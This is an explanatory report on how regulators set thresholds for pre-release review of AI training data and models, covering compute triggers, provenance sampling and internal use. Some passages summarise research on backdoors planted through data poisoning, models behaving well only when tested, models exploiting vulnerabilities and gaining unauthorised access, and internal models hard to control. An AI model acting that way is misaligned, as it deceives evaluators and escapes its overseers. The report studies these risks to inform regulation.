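# Stricter pre-release review of training data and models: how to set the thresholds

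## What a pre-release review checks

A pre-release review checks whether an artificial intelligence model, or the data used to train it, meets stated thresholds before the public can use the model. A threshold is a value that triggers a review or decides whether the data or model passes. The developer, an outside tester or a government body may do the review. Some reviews examine the training data, which is everything the model learns from directly. Others examine the finished model by giving it questions and tasks and judging the results.

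Most of these limits are new. A Chinese national standard with numerical limits for both data and models took effect in November 2025. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, in September 2025, and twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks that year. Governments and developers are now arguing over how tight the limits should be.

### From raw data to release

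Developers build a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages in order, and a review can take place at nearly every one.

A pre-release review starts with the training data. Developers collect text, images, audio and other material from the web, public datasets, paid suppliers and sometimes their own users. They clean it, remove duplicates and run filters, which are keyword lists or classifiers (models that sort items into categories) used to remove items from the data. Filters can wrongly flag a harmless item (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). In a data review, the developer or an outsider checks the training data against stated limits. The reviewer can sample a website or dataset before collection,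 to decide whether to use it at all, or sample what is left after filtering. The reviewer can also ask for the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and on what terms the developer obtained it.

Another review can take place just before training starts. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies tell their home government, and where possible the public, how much computation they expect to use, what the dataset contains and what capabilities they expect. For instance, a large amount of biological sequence data would suggest that the model may acquire biological skills with harmful uses. Computation, dataset size and capability tend to rise together fairly regularly, so an official could compare the figures and ask about any that do not fit the pattern.

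The developer then pretrains the model. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns from a very large body of data. The process takes up tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. If a reviewer finds a fault in the data before pretraining, the developer only has to delete the faulty data, but if the fault is found afterwards, the developer may have to choose between an imperfect repair and a second training run.

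Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model behaves. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. The examples used in post-training are also training data, so a review that covers only the pretraining data would miss them.

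The last things a review checks are the product and its release. A developer can host the model on its own servers and let people use it over the internet. It can then add guardrails, such as filters on what users type and what the model returns, watch for misuse, and withdraw the service if needed. Or it can release open weights, which means publishing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall open weights, and users can run them unmonitored and strip out safeguards more easily. Tests on the finished model matter in both cases, but with open weights they are the developer's last chance to change the outcome. The developer of a hosted model can continue the review after release, whenever it updates the model.

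### Three kinds of threshold

A trigger threshold determines which models a review must cover. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, placing its heavier duties on models whose training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of the computation. Crossing the threshold shows only that a model is large, not whether it is dangerous. Because smaller models can be dangerous too, the European AI Office can also designate models below the threshold.

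A data threshold determines whether data may be used for training. China's standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) bars a source (a web domain, data supplier or public dataset) if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

A model threshold determines whether the finished model is fit for release. The Chinese standard requires at least 90 percent of sampled items to be free of listed faults. Other frameworks state the limit as a capability, such as the ability to give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon. If the developer cannot rule out that the model has this capability, it adds protections and then judges the risk that remains. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards for this reason.

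Meeting one threshold does not guarantee meeting another. A model whose sources all met the 5 percent limit may still fail the 90 percent test, because models do not produce bad outputs at the same rate as bad content appears in their training data.

China sets numerical limits on the content of data, while EU and US rules rely mainly on disclosure and on testing models. The EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early ones vague. OpenAI's lists broad categories, such as public internet sources and licensed datasets, so copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. For the most advanced models, CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that all share the same core elements: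 a published safety framework, an assessment of the model's risks and measures to reduce them.

### Why check the data as well as the model

Training on some data is unlawful whatever the model does with it. The Chinese standard requires consent before a developer trains on personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive. It also forbids using web pages whose owners have blocked automated collection, and purchased data whose seller cannot document the source. A model may have trained on medical records without the patients' consent and never repeat any of them, so testing its outputs cannot settle whether the training was lawful. The evidence is in contracts, licences and collection logs.

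Other faults do not show in tests. In data poisoning, an attacker plants items in the training data to change how the model behaves. The result may be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports 2025 experiments that added between 100 and 500 planted samples to the pretraining data. Successful attacks produced models that wrote gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. Success depended mainly on the number of planted samples rather than their share of the data, so a percentage limit offers little protection. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports planted behaviour that survived post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. In one of its tests, the planted output appeared in response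 to ordinary prompts 0.0 percent of the time after post-training, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have passed those models. Reviewing the data gives a chance of finding the planted items, although a few hundred are easy to miss among billions.

The remaining reason is that post-training seldom erases dangerous knowledge. It can teach a model to refuse a request, but a user who has the weights can often bring the knowledge back with a little more training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. They therefore tried to keep models from learning a capability at all. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, filtered it out of the training data and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered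 model could have matched the largest filtered model in medicine with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long such ignorance lasts under attack. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data without documents about biology that could bear on weapons, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on such text. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training protections, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They concede that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, who might find good training material harder to get than computing time. Both experiments used models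 far smaller than today's leading ones, and neither tested real weapons knowledge. The results still give regulators a practical reason to review data early, especially for models that a developer plans to release with open weights.

### Why data review is not enough

A reviewer who has seen only the training data cannot tell how a model will perform with tools, because a model can use information that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from biology abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract, and a model with a web search tool could fetch such a text itself. The researchers note that a person could run the same search, which limits how much the model adds.

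Filtering also seems to work better at removing knowledge than at preventing bad conduct. When other research groups removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can become rude or willing to comply with harmful requests without training on any particular document. If they are right, a developer has to deal with bad conduct in post-training and check for it in the finished model.

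Capabilities can also come from data that nobody meant to include. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned some basic French from scraps of French in its English training documents. Much of a model's ability also no longer comes from pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use, and new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Two developers could therefore start from the same approved dataset and end up with models that pose quite different risks.

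Model tests also have gaps. According to the same assessment, results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, and models can now more often tell a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when tested could therefore pass. The main argument for doing both data review and model testing is that they miss different problems.

### The dispute over stricter limits

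Supporters of stricter limits point to harm that no one can undo after release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms. Where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance. The danger is also less hypothetical now that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer.

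The first objections to stricter review are delay and cost. Nobody benefits from a model while it is under review, and a rival abroad may not be waiting. The US administration has made this argument since early 2025, although in June 2026 it set up a voluntary arrangement for government access to models before release. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) adds that a trigger threshold drawn too broadly burdens relatively benign models. Belfield replies that paperwork costs little compared with a major training run, because companies already hold the information. That is persuasive for disclosure, but it does not address the cost of sampling a vast dataset or of months of expert testing.

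Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a premature law can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by letting companies design and disclose their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. Supporters of firm numerical limits think this gives companies too much discretion.

Pre-release review can also be used for censorship. The risks listed in the Chinese standard include the promotion of terrorism and the violation of privacy, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links the standards to the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The objection to censorship applies more to the list of risks than to the checking, since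 the same sampling method would work with a list limited to stolen personal data. But a government that already has the method in place can easily add to the list.

Critics also fear that review favours large firms, which can afford compliance staff and have influence with officials. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary review framework. Officials had previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Publishing the framework would answer much of the coalition's complaint about secrecy, but the cost of compliance is harder to address. SB 53 exempts smaller developers by covering only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves the risk that a company below that line will release a dangerous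 model.

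## Deciding which models and updates must be reviewed

Reviewers cannot examine every model, so somebody has to choose what triggers a review. California's SB 53 has useful criteria for this choice. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider how early a developer can know that the rules apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A trigger must also identify the dangerous models, but the triggers that do this best tend to give developers the least notice.

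### Training compute

Most laws start with compute because developers can estimate it before training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

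New York has adopted California's figure of 10²⁶. In March 2026, the governor signed amendments to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The July 2026 text of Representative Jay Obernolte's federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), also uses this figure.

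CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU threshold covered about six times as many models as the US one. These counts rely on outsiders' estimates for well-known models, and the true numbers are probably higher.

A developer has to reserve chips long before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for an estimate, accurate to within 30 percent, before pretraining begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission.

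The main drawback of a compute threshold is that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covers, or more so. California's governor made this point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. The EU can designate models below its threshold, and it also lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards to make this case, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

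### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on what the model can do, and the EU's underlying legal test is of this kind. A model falls under the heavier rules if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the compute figure only creates a presumption that they do. The standard rises as the best models improve.

The US government uses a capability trigger with no compute threshold. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

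A test based on a cyber benchmark can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, but it would miss a model whose only dangerous skill was in biology. It can also underestimate a model if the testers do not find the prompts or tools that bring out its full ability.

A model's capability is also hard to know early. A developer can forecast it from smaller models, and the European Commission accepts forecasts as evidence, but nobody can test the model before it exists. Keeping the review threshold secret adds to the uncertainty. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that developers should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. It recommends publishing the threshold and keeping the test methods classified, as US export rules did for decades with encryption bit lengths. A developer could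 aim just below a published threshold, although this is harder if the test stays secret.

### Developer revenue

A company's revenue shows how much compliance work it can afford but gives no information about its model. SB 53 uses revenue only to add duties for developers it already covers. Any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York now does the same, having replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

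A company knows its revenue well in advance, and outsiders can check it against audited accounts. The weakness of a revenue threshold is that a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell could spend billions of dollars on training and still have only the lighter duties in California.

The FRONTIER Act would partly close this gap by counting spending as well. A developer would be "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and it would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. Because a company must meet both conditions, a laboratory with no revenue would still not be covered. Lawmakers could fix that by making spending sufficient on its own.

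Legislators have also tried setting thresholds by the cost of a single model. An early version of the RAISE Act covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost at least $100 million to train. It also covered models that cost at least $5 million and were made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. CSIS links the distillation rule to concern over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model. New York dropped both cost tests. CSIS points out that a rule naming one technique fails when developers find another way to make small models powerful.

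### Kind of data

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and protein sequences. The concern was that a specialised model much smaller than a leading language model could help someone design a dangerous organism. Training a model of 7 billion parameters on 3 trillion units of sequence data would have taken about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, which is above the lower threshold.

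This is a rare trigger based on the kind of data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the state bills that CSIS compared keep the order's general threshold, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act have no biological threshold. All three cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so a model trained only on genomes would probably fall outside them, whatever its size. The EU also has a 10²³ threshold, but uses it to decide when a model that produces language, or makes images or video from text, counts as general-purpose and takes on basic duties.

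A data trigger gives reviewers the most notice, because the developer chooses the data before training starts. Reviewers can also check that choice against provenance records. The 2023 order's trigger was weak because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, so a developer could avoid it by adding ordinary text until sequences made up less than half the data. A limit on the total amount of sequence data would be harder to avoid. Neither version would cover a general model that learned its biology from scientific papers.

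### Number of users and open weights

The EU can consider a model's reach when it designates models below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A threshold based on user numbers can cover models whose modest faults would affect many people, but not a dangerous model with few users. It suits a follow-up review better than a first one, because nobody knows the number of users until after release.

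Releasing a model's weights openly justifies stricter review because the developer cannot recall them. The developer knows whether it plans to release the weights, though it may decide late, and thieves may publish weights that it meant to keep private. If open release alone triggered review, the rule would also cover a very large number of small, harmless models. Open release works better as a reason to apply a lower compute or capability threshold. The EU takes a related approach by excusing many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

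### A worked example

For many language models, a developer can estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training process corrects it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens gives:

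6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula assumes that every parameter is active for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their developers should count only the active ones.

A reviewer can check the figure against the hardware used. The Commission's second method multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. With chips that peak at 989 trillion operations per second and run at half that speed, this model would need about 10 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips for three weeks. If the developer's records showed 20,000 chips running for three months, the reviewer would have good reason to ask what the remaining time was used for.

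| Rule | Trigger | Does it cover the example? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP, and produces language, or images or video from text | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶; extra duties above $500 million revenue | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | No |
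| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10²⁶; extra duties by revenue and spending | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Classified cyber benchmark | Depends on the result |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ if mainly biological sequences | Only if mainly biological sequences |

The example reaches 18 percent of the California threshold, so the developer's revenue does not matter there. It exceeds the EU threshold by enough that a 30 percent error would not change the result. If the estimate were 9 × 10²⁴, the same error could put the true figure on either side of the EU threshold. Anyone applying the EU rule should also check the current text, because the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline records amendments in 2026 and the Commission can change the threshold.

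### How capability rises without crossing the line

Suppose the example model has a skill that worries regulators. If better training methods halve the compute needed for that skill, the next developer can reach it with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new model would pose the same danger but fall below the EU's presumption threshold.

Post-training can have a similar effect. Both the EU and California count its compute toward their thresholds. But a developer starting from 1.8 × 10²⁵ could use another 8.2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, more than four times the compute used in pretraining, before reaching California's threshold. De Mooy points out that post-training can change a model's capabilities with little compute, so the developer may need far less than that. Extra computation while the model is in use doesn't count toward the training total.

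Distillation creates another gap, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. A small model can therefore gain much of a larger one's ability and stay under the threshold. The developer does have to count the compute it used to generate private training examples, including any it threw away.

The obvious remedy is to change the threshold, but experts disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow, or it will also cover models well behind the frontier. If the aim is to catch a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because better methods allow smaller training runs to produce models that pose that danger. The EU can adjust its threshold and add benchmarks. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise theirs,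 even though it directs them to consider better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it.

De Mooy proposes using compute as a screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and other checks. A regulator could set a low compute threshold, require a short set of tests for every model above it, and reserve the full review for models that score high on those tests. More developers would have to do some work, but few would face a long delay. This seems the most defensible design for anyone starting from scratch, provided the tests cover more than one kind of danger.

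### Which updates need a new review

Developers change their models constantly. If every change needed a full review, they would put off even safety fixes, but if a model were reviewed only once, the review would soon be out of date.

The EU treats a model as the same model from the start of pretraining, so no update by its own developer makes it a new one. The developer of a model with systemic risk must still keep assessing it, with more thorough checks before key decisions.

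A different, indicative rule applies when another company modifies the model. That company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the example model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

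The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for ordinary uses, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. By the formula above, the heaviest retraining attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to pretrain such a model. A company could undo a safeguard this way and stay far below the limit.

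California requires a new report before a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but large developers define that term themselves in their safety frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would have federal officials set the criteria within 180 days of enactment. Its definition covers changes in how a model reaches users as well as changes in training. Releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model or adding a new feature would count if the change warrants a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This is an improvement because giving a model new tools can matter more than another month of training.

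A workable rule would require a short, fixed set of tests for every update, and a full review if the scores rise by more than a stated amount above those of the last fully reviewed version. If a developer compares each update only with the one before, twelve monthly updates that each add 5 percent of the original compute will all look minor, though together they add 60 percent. Some changes should lead to a full review whatever the scores, such as releasing the weights or removing a guardrail that an earlier approval relied on.

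### Whether internal use counts as release

A developer can use a powerful model for months before anyone outside the company sees it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

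The report relies on what insiders told journalists, not on published test results, but it points to a serious flaw in pre-release rules. If a company never releases its most dangerous model, a review triggered by release never happens. Stricter limits could make this worse by giving companies another reason not to release such models.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not require a public report on the model. Both laws partly fill this gap by requiring a large developer's safety framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer can choose in California but must agree with the state in New York. The FRONTIER Act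 has a similar reporting rule and would also have outside assessors examine internal use at very large developers.

The European Commission, by contrast, treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. But the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An unreleased model that helps to design its successor could fall within that exception, even if it is among the company's most powerful. The US voluntary framework ties its 30-day period to the planned release to trusted partners, so it requires no check on earlier internal use.

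Developers have to run a model to test it, so a review should not be required before all internal use. A better time is when the developer moves from testing the model to using it for work. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it does not define "extensively." A regulator could do so by requiring a review before a model gets access to the company's main code or training systems, or can act on the internet without a person approving each step. These events would be harder for outsiders to verify than a public launch, so the rule would need to require access logs and give some right to inspect them.

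## Checking where the training data came from

Once a model falls within the scope of a review, the reviewer can start examining its training data by checking where the data came from. This mostly involves checking records rather than content.

### Listing, sorting and matching the sources

The developer first lists every source it used for pretraining and post-training, with the date it obtained the data and the number of tokens that went into training. The reviewer can compare this list with the compute estimate, which uses the same token count. If the developer of the example model based its estimate on 15 trillion tokens but lists sources for only 13 trillion, it has to explain the other 2 trillion. Part of the gap may be data that the model trained on more than once, so the list should also give how many times the model trained on each source.

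The developer then sorts the sources by how it obtained them, because the evidence differs for each method. An open dataset comes with a licence. Data that the developer's own crawler collected from the web should have a log of addresses and times. Purchased data has a contract, and data from users needs their authorisation.

Some sources are easy to put in the wrong group. An open dataset may contain only links to images on other people's websites. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China that also sets the 5 percent limit on harmful content, requires a developer that downloads the images to treat them as data it crawled itself, so the licence on the list of links is not enough.

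Once each source has a matching record, the reviewer samples the records. An appendix to the standard gives a test for each kind of source.

| Kind of source | Minimum sample | What every sampled item needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | 10 percent of the datasets | Compliance with the licence, or written authorisation |
| Own crawl | 1,000 items | A collection record, such as the time and the source |
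| Own crawl, second check | A further 100 items | No sign that the owner had forbidden collection |
| Purchased data | 10 percent of purchase records | A contract, the seller's commitments and evidence on source, quality and safety, and proof that the developer reviewed them |
| User input | 10 percent of the data, or 1,000 items | A record of the user's authorisation |

The appendix is for reference, so an assessor may use other methods. Under these tests, a developer fails the check if any sample contains even one bad item.

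### How much the samples can find

The strictness of a rule that allows no failures depends on the sample size. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the pages in a crawl come from sites that had forbidden collection, a sample of 100 pages will contain none of them about 37 percent of the time. After a clean result, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident only that the forbidden share is below about 3 percent, which in a crawl of a billion pages could mean 30 million pages. A clean sample of 1,000 lowers that limit to about 0.3 percent. The larger sample takes more work, because the reviewer has to find out what each site's rules were on the day of the crawl. Developers can greatly reduce this work by saving a copy of the site's instructions to crawlers (its robots.txt file) with each page.

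The 10 percent rule for datasets and purchases is weaker. A developer with 40 open datasets may have to show licences for only four of them. If one of the 40 has no valid licence, the reviewer will miss it nine times out of ten. If five have no valid licence, the reviewer will miss all five 57 percent of the time. Forty licences are not much to read, so a stricter rule could require the reviewer to check them all. If the list is too long for that, it makes sense to start with the datasets that supplied the most tokens.

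For user input, a company with millions of conversations can choose the 1,000-item option. The standard also requires companies to let users turn off training on what they type, and if the switch is in a menu, it must be within four clicks of the main screen. The reviewer should compare the sampled items with the opt-out log to check whether the company kept using data from people who had opted out.

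All these tests show that a record exists, but the record may be wrong. Someone who publishes a dataset under an open licence may not have the rights to its contents. To catch this, the reviewer has to trace a few items from each large source back to the original page or author.

### What the companion standard adds

A second Chinese standard from the same agencies, GB/T 45652-2025, covers only training data. The final text, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025, the same day as GB/T 45654-2025. CSET translated a draft into English as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024). The final version differs from that draft in ways that matter to a reviewer.

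Under the final version, developers must record the address of each website they collect from. For an outside dataset, they must record its name and origin and keep the contract or licence. For user data, they must record the service and an identifier for the user. If they fine-tune a model on output from an AI service, they must record the provider, the version and when they obtained the output.

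Developers must also keep training data in separate, labelled batches so that they can trace its content later, which is useful when a source turns out to be bad. In July 2026 China's internet regulator announced that a campaign begun in April had taken down nine open-source datasets for breaking the rules, according to 凤凰网's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). A developer with good batch records could quickly find out whether it had used any of them, and in which training run.

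The draft required developers to attach source details, or metadata, to "all" data samples. The final version drops "all" and lists what the metadata must contain when a developer adds it. In the accompanying test, an assessor draws at least 1,000 processed items for each type of source, and every one must have the right metadata. A developer that labelled only part of its data would probably still fail.

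The final version also has a new rule that is hard to apply. Each type of data, such as code, images or text in one language, must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1 percent of that type. No type could therefore have more than 100 sources. GB/T 45654-2025 counts a single web domain as a source, and by that definition an ordinary crawl would fail, because a large crawl covers far more than 100 domains. The rule makes sense only if "source" here means something broader, such as an entire crawl, but GB/T 45652-2025 does not define the term. A regulator copying the rule would need to define it.

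Keeping a user identifier with each item creates its own privacy risk because it links the text to a person. The standard recommends removing identifying details and separately storing anything that could restore them. A developer can do both by labelling the items with a code and keeping the key in another system with tighter access.

### Excluding copyrighted and personal data

Provenance records also help reviewers decide whether copyrighted or personal data can stay in the training set. Almost any recent article or photograph is copyrighted, so finding copyrighted material in a sample proves little. Reviewers need to know whether the developer had permission or another legal ground for using it.

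Under GB/T 45654-2025, the assessor checks copyright compliance mainly by looking at how the developer's organisation handles it. The assessor interviews the person responsible for intellectual property, checks that rights holders have a way to complain, and puts test questions to the finished service. GB/T 45652-2025 adds a sample of at least 1,000 processed items, for which the assessor looks for evidence that the developer identified and dealt with serious infringement risks. A developer that finds infringing material before training must not use it.

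The test for personal data is stricter. The assessor draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and any item with personal information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. The assessor then draws at least 4,000 more to check that any sensitive information has separate consent or another legal basis. If 0.1 percent of items contained personal information without consent or another legal basis, a sample of 4,000 would include none of those items about 2 percent of the time.

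A developer that trains on a web crawl cannot ask everyone named on a billion pages for consent, so it has to remove the names or rely on the other legal grounds. Whether it can pass the review therefore depends more on how broadly the regulator interprets those grounds than on the size of the sample.

GB/T 45652-2025 also requires developers to delete a person's information on request within a set time. Deleting it from the dataset does not remove it from a model already trained on it.

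### What public summaries reveal

The EU and California rely more on publication. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data across twelve categories. According to Orr, these include the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it contains private data, copyrighted material or synthetic (computer-generated) data.

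The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. In the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, large developers must list the top 10 percent of the web domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took. A newspaper might find its website in an EU summary, whereas a Californian summary may state only that the data includes copyrighted material. Both summaries are public, and neither has to list individual works.

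Orr argues that more detail would not solve the problem. A list of contents shows what a developer included but not why, and it gives people no way to contest the choice. He gives the example of web crawlers, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each run. Outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites belonging to institutions. Orr also argues that people build datasets through improvised decisions, and that the documentation they write afterwards makes the process look more orderly than it was.

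A list of sources cannot show why a dataset is skewed, but it can answer simpler questions, such as whether a developer used a particular archive. Some rights holders may need to know only that. A reviewer who wants the reasons can ask for records made while the dataset was being built, such as the crawler's settings, the sources the developer rejected and changes to the filters. Setting a threshold for these records would be difficult because regulators have not agreed on what counts as a good reason for including a source.

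### Trade secrets and confidential inspection

Developers object that rivals could use a detailed disclosure to copy their choice of data and its proportions, which they work out through expensive experiments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged AB 2013 in court partly on this ground. It argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, and the First Amendment by compelling speech. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

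The objection is stronger for some records than for others. A competitor could use the exact proportions of a training mix, but would gain much less from knowing that the developer had a valid licence for one dataset. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits have also encouraged developers to reveal as little as possible.

Confidential inspection would protect most of the sensitive information. An inspector could examine the full records under a duty of secrecy, then publish the sample size, the number of failures and the share of the data the records covered. The Chinese tests already rely on records that assessors can see but the public cannot. The EU also has part of such a system, since the AI Act requires many developers to keep technical documentation, including where their data came from, and provide it to the AI Office on request.

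The drawback is that rights holders would have to trust the inspector and still could not search for their own work. The inspector could run searches for them. A photographer might submit a file or a web address, and the inspector would answer only whether it was in the training data. This would tell the photographer more than a public summary does, without revealing the rest of the dataset. It would also give rights holders evidence for lawsuits, so developers would probably resist it.

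### What Chinese police found in 2026

Police in China inspected registered AI models and services across the country during 2026, and the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published the results on 6 December. More than 60 percent of the companies inspected had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026). The bureau did not say how many companies police inspected, name any of them or announce any penalties.

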